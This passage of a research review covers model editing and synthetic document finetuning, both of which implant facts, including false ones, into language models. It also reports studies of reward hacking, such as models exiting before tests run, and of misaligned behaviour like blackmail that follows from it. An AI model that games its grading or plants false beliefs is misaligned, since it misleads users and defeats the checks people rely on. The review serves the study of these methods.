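If (1, 0) is a protected key in the tiny example, the edit may use only the second direction. Adding a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) still makes (1, 1) return (3, 1), and (1, 0) now keeps its value. But (1, −1), which ROME's edit did not change, now returns (−1, −1), because the guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. In practice the guarantee is also approximate, because real keys use almost every direction a little and AlphaEdit has to treat the least used ones as free.

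After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases. The figure was 64.4 percent with ROME and 65.7 percent with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once. But AlphaEdit lowered the model's score on neighboring facts that should have stayed the same, from 89.5 to 67.9 percent.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports nearly the same figures for Llama 3 8B. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer model families. Large numbers of edits also damaged the model's general abilities and its refusal of unsafe requests.

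### Repeating the new fact

These success rates mostly show that the model repeats the new fact when a prompt asks for it. That is a weak test, because ROME chooses *v*<sub>∗</sub> to make the model do this. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 XL, finetuning one layer produced the new answer 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for ROME. When they reworded the question, the finetuned model's score fell to 47.2 percent.

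In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods with only slightly harder questions. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On the dataset that contains this example, Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6 percent of the ordinary prompts and 73.1 percent of the negated ones.

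AlphaEdit's error rate on negated prompts ranged from 4.2 to 87.5 percent, so the results are less uniform than Liu and colleagues suggest when they say that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. Language models can also mishandle negation without any edit, so a useful baseline would be how often the original model completes "is not" with "French".

The other test avoids negation by asking whether a statement of the new fact is true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93.4 percent of the time on the same dataset, but judged the statement correctly only 37.3 percent of the time. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0 and 31.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and all nine methods scored close to that on a second dataset.

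Liu and colleagues suspect that an edit links the subject's name to a new word without teaching the model what the sentence means. To test this, they edited models with the negated sentence, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". After edits made with AlphaEdit, Llama answered the prompt without "not" with the edit's target word, such as "English", 83.0 percent of the time.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related limit. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model writes as if the tower were there only when the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt reverses the subject and object, the model behaves as if it were unedited. In the post's example, it writes about the Colosseum, which would be reasonable with or without the edit, but the post reports the same outcome for many other pairs. ROME's design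 makes this likely because the model retrieves the new value using a key derived from the subject's name.

An edit that passes the usual test can still fail in three ways. The model may not update other facts that depend on the new one, the old fact may still be recoverable, or the edit may fade with further training. Each failure needs its own test, because an edit can fade without the old fact returning.

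### What follows from a changed fact

Suppose a model learned that Joe Biden is president of the United States, and an edit changes this to Donald Trump. The edited model should also change its answer to "Where was the president born?" from Scranton to New York City, and its answer about the president's spouse from Jill Biden to Melania Trump. Its weights probably already encode these facts about Trump, so it only has to combine them with the new one.

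A model edited to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden can still fail two-step questions, such as where the president was born. It may have a separate association between "the president's wife" and Jill Biden, which the edit didn't change. It may also retrieve "Trump" in too late a layer to look up his birthplace before answering. Having the model first write "The president is Donald Trump" could help, because the second step then becomes an ordinary question about Trump. Testers should also check that the original model could answer the same two-step questions about Biden, since a failure may otherwise reflect weak reasoning rather than a weak edit.

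Two benchmarks from 2023 made it standard to test whether an edit also changes what a model outputs about related facts. RippleEdits, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, contains about 5,000 edits. If an edit gives Johnny Depp a new son, for example, the benchmark checks whether Lily-Rose Depp has a new brother. Editing methods often failed to make these related changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. MQuAKE, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, uses multi-step questions, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has made Rishi Sunak prime minister. Edited models recalled the new facts well but did very badly on the multi-step questions.

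Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which edited models still often failed multi-step questions because they had overfitted to the edit. When Liu and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' own method, MEMIT-LTI, to edit Qwen2.5 7B with facts from MQuAKE, the model gave the new answer 57.0 percent of the time but passed the true-or-false check only 15.5 percent of the time. A model that doesn't endorse the new fact is unlikely to reason from it reliably.

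A defender of editing can reply, as Hase and colleagues do, that some of these tests have no single correct answer. An edit that makes Trump president doesn't settle whether Kamala Harris is still vice president, since that depends on how Biden left office. If an edit makes English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, her parents may have been English, or she may have grown up abroad. A test that accepts only one of these possibilities will mark other reasonable answers wrong.

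This reply doesn't apply equally to every test. The president's birthplace follows from the edit and a fact about Trump that the edit gives no reason to doubt. The answer to the true-or-false check follows from the new fact alone. Failures on the simplest questions are therefore the most serious, because their right answers are the hardest to dispute.

### Bringing back the old fact

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edits that fail when certain text is added to the prompt, which they call *superficial editing*. After an edit, Llama 3 8B correctly completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name. When the researchers put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, the model answered Biden again.

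The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model returned to the old answer with each of three kinds of added text. Without the added text, all three methods produced the new answer every time.

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
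| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which an edited model had already returned to the old answer in a first round of testing, so these rates don't apply to edits in general. The added text also names the old answer, which can influence even an unedited model, as it did in the preference dialogues.

To find the cause, the researchers ran the edited model with and without the added text, then copied hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying the early-layer state at the end of the subject's name made the new answer less likely. Copying the late-layer state at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one. The added text therefore seems to weaken the new fact in early layers and bring back the old one in late layers.

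Certain attention heads in the late layers helped keep the old answer likely after an edit. Xie and colleagues converted each head's output directly into word probabilities and switched off the heads that gave the old answer a probability above 10 percent. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads are only part of the cause.

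They then divided each head's output into directions. If *x* is the head's input and *W*<sub>O</sub> is its output matrix, then

*W*<sub>O</sub>*x* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> λ<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>, with λ<sub>*i*</sub> = σ<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>*x*.

The directions *u*<sub>*i*</sub> and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> are the matrix's singular vectors, and σ<sub>*i*</sub> measures how strongly the matrix turns one into the other. So the matrix determines which output directions are available, and the prompt determines how much of each the head uses. In one head, the 10 percent of directions that most favored the old answer had that answer among their five most likely words in 73.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent for the new answer. Removing such directions lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4 to 48.6 percent.

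Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions contain the original knowledge. However, the heads may be copying the old name from the added text, which would produce much the same pattern even if the edit had erased the fact.

Better evidence that the old fact survives comes from an experiment that doesn't mention it in the prompt. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a set of weights that every edit depends on. They trained a *mask*, a list of weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits, such as one that makes the model say Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The training rewarded masks that brought back the old answers, set few weights to zero and otherwise changed the model little.

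The researchers then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on, in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The mask removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in one edited matrix, depending on the model and method. The models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 percent of cases before the mask was applied, and in 68 to 82 percent afterwards.

Subtracting ROME's added matrix restores the original model exactly, so it is unsurprising that an edit can be undone. The new finding is that one mask can undo many edits without any information about what they changed, although the test edits involved the same ten kinds of facts as the training edits. In GPT-2 XL, an edit produced a signal about 35 times stronger than normal, and later attention layers drew heavily on it. The mask removed most of this extra attention. Applying the mask while ROME was making new edits reduced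 ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 percent.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, and that this is why edits don't spread to related facts. The recovered answers are good evidence of suppression. Suppression is a plausible but less certain explanation for why edits don't spread, because the experiments tested whether old facts came back and didn't test whether the new ones affected related answers. The experiments also didn't include AlphaEdit.

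### Edits after further training

Developers often finetune a model for a new task, which can damage an earlier edit even if the training text is unrelated to the edit. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in ordinary training. They removed text related to these facts from the finetuning data.

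After Llama 3 8B was trained on questions and answers, it still gave 37.4 percent of the answers that ROME had edited in, compared with 82.4 percent of the ordinary facts. It kept 63.4 percent of the edits made by finetuning a single layer, and 81.5 percent of those made by MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. But Wen and Zhang report that the editing itself had already reduced the ordinary facts to about 80 percent, and that the later training did little further harm. MALMEN's edits started at 100 percent, so they faded more than the ordinary facts did.

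When an edit faded, the old fact usually didn't return. In one example, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and GPT-2 XL then gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2 percent. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, the model's three most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the old fact well, which seems to conflict with the mask experiment. Both observations can be correct, because training can disturb an edit without removing the signal that suppresses the old answer.

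In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training an edited model further. *Full finetuning* can change all the weights. *Low-rank finetuning* keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, which limits the number of directions in which each weight matrix can effectively change. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of 1,000 edits before and after training on commonsense questions. The low-rank column gives the range for two similar methods, LoRA and DoRA.

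| Model and editing method | Before | After low-rank | After full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5–85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 81.7–84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5–45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5–55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.0–46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5–51.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full finetuning removes more edits than low-rank finetuning. This is true on average, but the results vary by model and editing method. Across different numbers of edits, full finetuning reduced the edits' success rate by only 4.5 percent in GPT-J, less than low-rank finetuning did, but by 74.4 percent in Llama 2. In GPT-2 XL, it removed most edits made with AlphaEdit but hardly affected those made with MEMIT. A developer can't assume that one kind of finetuning is safer for edits without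 testing the particular model and editing method.

Some of the study's figures are also hard to reconcile. For GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, it reports that low-rank finetuning undid 25.3 percent of the successful ones. But the success rate fell from 89.8 to 50.0 percent, which implies that at least 44 percent of the successful edits were undone, unless the two figures define success differently.

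The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they lie in directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them without raising the training loss. This explanation is doubtful because, in the simplest form of training, text whose keys don't use a direction leaves the matrix unchanged in that direction. The edits may instead fail because later training changes earlier layers, so the subject's name no longer produces the key that the edit was made for.

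Later training also made some failed edits succeed. Full finetuning raised the success rate of MEMIT's 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL by 3.4 percentage points, although the training questions were unrelated to the edited facts. For example, an edited model gave Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as "United States" before finetuning and as "English", the edit's target, afterward. Cheng and colleagues think that other edits had been suppressing "English" and that finetuning removed this conflict. But they also found that models often replaced lost edits with more common answers, so the model may have drifted to "English" because it is a common word. A correct answer after training is therefore weak evidence that the edit recovered.

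Leaving the edited layers unchanged during later training may help preserve an edit. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then finetuned only the last eight of its 48 layers. The model kept edited facts about as well as unedited ones. Finetuning only the late layers also left every layer before the edit unchanged, so the subject's name continued to produce the same key.

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, training only the unedited layers left a success rate of 60.3 percent, compared with 90.6 percent after training all layers. But the paper also gives 90.6 percent for GPT-2 XL, and its other results for Llama 2 after low-rank finetuning of all layers are 52.4 and 56.9 percent. If the 90.6 percent for Llama 2 is a mix-up, leaving the edited layers out of the finetuning helped slightly in that model as well.

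## Training a model on documents that assert a new fact

In *synthetic document finetuning*, one language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a fact were true, and a second model trains on them. Unlike a knowledge edit, this method doesn't target a chosen part of the weights. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how deeply the second model believes the fact. In one example, the new fact is that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C).

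The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which professional bakers use 450°F. It includes reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of documents that could mention this, thinks up specific documents of each kind, and writes them.
3. A model criticizes and revises each document.
4. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict the text.

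The description includes details that a one-sentence edit leaves open. For example, if the new fact is that gravity follows a different law, the description could specify whether a year would still have the same length. The documents for one fact are about 500 tokens each and total 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5.

Each synthetic document begins with a short tag. If its words are *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training reduces

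*L*(θ) = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*w*<sub>*t*</sub> | tag, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model learns to write the text after the tag but not the tag itself. Models trained without the tag and the web pages often brought up the new fact when answering distantly related questions.

### Three parts of belief depth

*Belief depth* is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation.

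*Generality* means that the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, give advice on temperature safety in a commercial bakery, and roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

*Robustness* means that the model still treats the fact as true when prompted to doubt it. In one test, the model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, it had to find the error in a text that stated the fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

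For *internal representation*, the researchers used probes to check whether the model's hidden states treat the new statement like other true statements.

They tested 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 |
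| After the model's training data ends | 5 | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The cake fact counts as egregious, partly because the full version also calls for frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

### Using a fact and defending it

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with two other ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B the same facts. The first was a system prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive ones for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, which is meant to change one fact while leaving a sample of others unchanged.

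Both the prompt and the documents made the model use most of the facts in its work, though it used egregious ones less reliably in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method links one subject to one object, so the researchers had to break each description into many such pairs. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't help consistently.

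Models were more likely to keep a false fact under challenge if they had been trained on documents asserting it than if it was only in their prompt. In one example, each model was told to distrust its recent training and then asked about the Kansas vote. The document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the model with the false result in its prompt replied that voters had defeated it. Across the experiment, the instruction lowered belief only slightly after document training but substantially after prompting. Prompted models also often gave up the fact in the debates, while document-trained models usually kept it, except for some of the egregious facts.

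A model can therefore apply a claim in code, advice and estimates but fail to defend it when questioned. The same could happen with a correction typed into a chat, which is also text in the context. An assistant that uses "Geneva" for the train and the hotel may still return to "Lyon" when somebody asks whether it is sure, and a test that only checks later tasks would miss this.

The instruction to doubt may exaggerate the difference, though, because a false claim in the prompt is easy to single out, while a document-trained model has to search everything it has learned for the error. The printed debate about Kansas is also a mild challenge. Claude argues that such a narrow result could hardly have had such large consequences, but never cites the official count.

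Document-trained models gave up the implanted fact much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth than when the evidence was weaker. But search results that supported the falsehood swayed the original model about as easily. The models seem to accept detailed text in their context whether or not it is true, so giving up the implanted fact is weak evidence that they had reconsidered the question.

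More reasoning made little difference to the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3 32B and had the model generate up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning about each answer to look for contradictions. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10 percent of cases. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still gave the false figure of 450°F.

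Some beliefs were inconsistent even without new evidence. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text. A language model judged nearly all these answers, and the researchers excluded any it labeled ambiguous, so the results cover only answers that revealed a belief.

### Two kinds of probe

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They counted an implanted fact as believed only if the probe classified the new statement as true and the original one as false. Most facts except the egregious ones passed, both after prompting and after document training. The probe therefore gave a similar result for models that defended a fact when challenged and models that abandoned it.

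Researchers trained a stricter probe to find any direction in the hidden states that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

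The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a statement that the probe classifies as false. The probe partly responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, so it may have picked up a trace of their writing style.

### What the model takes from the documents

Varying the training documents improves a model's ability to generalize from a new fact more than its ability to answer direct questions about it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on questions about consequences and estimates. A developer who checks only direct answers could therefore miss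 the difference.

In another experiment, the researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on them still implanted the fact, except at the egregious level. The model absorbed a claim it could clearly recognize as false, though the recognition and the training happened separately.

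When the training conversations asked the model to *pretend* that the fact was true, the model did not come to believe it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. So if a developer's training examples present a correction as part of a role, the model may learn to follow the correction only in that role.

Document training can also change beliefs it was not meant to change. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) asked models whether invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite", were real. The original Qwen3 8B gave an average probability of 0.8 percent that they were. After document training on a single false fact, the average rose to 34.3 percent. The models remained just as confident about real things, so they had mainly become more credulous.

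### Training a model to believe its prompt

Document training needs a new run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with *prompt-conditioned* training, which aims to make one model believe whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. Each training example had a fact in that part, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

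An answer counted as belief only if the model used the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, this *belief rate* was 0.09 for the original Qwen3 8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. The exact level is less certain, because an appendix gives 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000 for answers that never mention the prompt. The higher figures may therefore include some answers that do. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6 over the same range.

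After this training, a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on about 90 percent of the facts, but at most 20 percent of the time without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the marked text. That is a failure for their purpose, which is to test how a model behaves when it takes a fact for granted. Following the text would be enough for a correction, since an assistant that writes "your notes say Geneva" and then books Geneva has done what the user wanted.

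To look beyond the model's answers, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a hidden state into the words it would make more likely at the end of the computation. The lens multiplies the hidden state *h*<sub>*l*</sub> in layer *l* by a matrix *J*<sub>*l*</sub> that estimates how changes in that layer affect the last one. The model's output step then turns *J*<sub>*l*</sub>*h*<sub>*l*</sub> into a ranking of words. They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

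The average count was 0.534 just after the original model had read a false fact in the marked part of the prompt, and 0.007 just after it had read a true one. In the trained model, the average was 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. A model that had learned one false fact from documents had a count of 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for other false facts.

The trained model may have shown few signs of doubt because it took the fact to be true, or because it had learned not to check anything in that part of the prompt. On another set of false statements, the trained models' count of such signs was between 0.31 and 0.34 when the statements were elsewhere in the system prompt, and at most 0.01 when they were in the marked part. The original model's counts were 1.74 and 1.46, respectively. Training therefore reduced signs of doubt in general, and the marking removed nearly all that remained.

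After a user had objected twice, the trained model still asserted the false fact in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. Models trained on documents about one particular fact kept asserting it even more often under pressure.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the share that survived two objections to 55 percent. But they warn that the reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, which makes a higher score harder to trust. The model could have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt.

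In one of their failed attempts, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had almost stopped writing reasoning, where it might have mentioned its source.

### A belief that later training does not follow

Another test of a belief is how it affects what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, September 2026) applied this test to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a coding model might make its program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack in training can become deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. In earlier experiments, telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this spread.

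Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same view in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke more favorably of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks, kept it in debates, and approved more of its own hacked solutions. The training had succeeded by the behavioral tests of belief depth.

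The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which taught the model to cheat. They combined ten measures of bad behavior into one score, including whether the model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Training on the documents made the outcome worse. Models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on the run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not. An instruction in the training prompt with much the same message as the documents kept the score about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

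In a different case, documents could affect what a model learned from later training. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. Training on these documents and then on the coding problems made the model reason about ethical questions this way much more often. Neither kind of training had a comparable effect alone.

Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can create a new association more easily than it can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The documents mentioned reward hacking so often that they may have strengthened the old link, and training on them raised the score on one measure even before the coding problems. The instruction was also in the context during every attempt, but the model may not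 have drawn on the documents while it was coding.

The study used one model and one set of problems, and the implanted view was a judgment about acceptable conduct rather than a fact. Its results still give developers a reason to repeat their tests after further training, because a model may express a corrected view, and even reason from it, but still learn from later training as if it held the old one.

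### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Document training is meant to instill a deep belief, but models can also learn false claims from repetitive text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. They trained matching copies of the models on the true capitals instead.

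The researchers then tested decisions with a game. A board has eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. A fixed program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picks the city that best fits the answers. The model never sees the whole board. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent. The direct test compares only the true and the false capital.

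| Model | Prefers false capital, direct test | False capital picked, true training | False capital picked, false training | True capital picked, true training | True capital picked, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

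All eight models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time in the direct test. In the game, training on the false claims raised the share of false capitals by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The game hides part of the effect because its program corrects isolated errors. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the program usually picks the false one only if at least three of those four answers favor it. In the smallest model, individual answers favored the false capital 42.4 percent of the time after false training and about 28 percent after true training. If the four answers were independent, three or more would favor the false capital in about 21 percent of games after false training and 7 percent after true training, which is close to what happened.

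Even so, 42.4 percent is far below the 100 percent on the direct test, so most of the gap in this model arises before the program picks a city. The repeated statements taught the model to complete a sentence about the capital but had less effect on its answers to a differently worded question. This agrees with the finding that training on paraphrases produces good direct answers but generalizes less well than training on varied documents.

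A model could also answer a direct question correctly even though training had changed its decisions. After training with 500 statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The false capital's average share of the preference between the two had risen from almost zero to about 46 percent, so the preference for the true capital had nearly disappeared. A test that records only which answer the model prefers would miss this change.

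Some of the wrong choices were cities other than the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose false capitals only 10.3 points more often. When some answers are based on Paris and others on Berlin, the program can arrive at a third city. Counting only the model's choices of Berlin would therefore underestimate the damage.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a false story from real Facebook posts in January 2020, that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

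In 15 of 36 answers, the model claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 claims came in response to prompts that never mentioned arson. The count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across runs. The models often still claimed the arrests had happened after they stopped repeating the inflated number, "183", so checking for that number alone would not show whether a model has stopped relying on the posts.

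### Replacing an error with the truth

Most of these experiments replace a true fact with a false one, while people who correct a model usually want to replace a false claim with a true one. A true correction may be easier to implant because it agrees with more of what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues found that document training worked better for statements that were more probable according to the original model, and that this probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their measures.

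But an outdated fact can also appear in years of training text. If a company has a new chief executive, most pages about the company in the model's training data may still name the old one. The invented events dated after the end of the training data resemble news, but the model had little or nothing to unlearn about them.

Tian and Rizoiu tested correction in the usual direction, from false to true, by taking models that had learned false facts and training them further on the truth. This restored the correct answers but not the decisions based on them. However, the models had learned the errors through the same kind of narrow, repetitive training as the corrections. A mistake learned from millions of varied pages could be harder or easier to remove.
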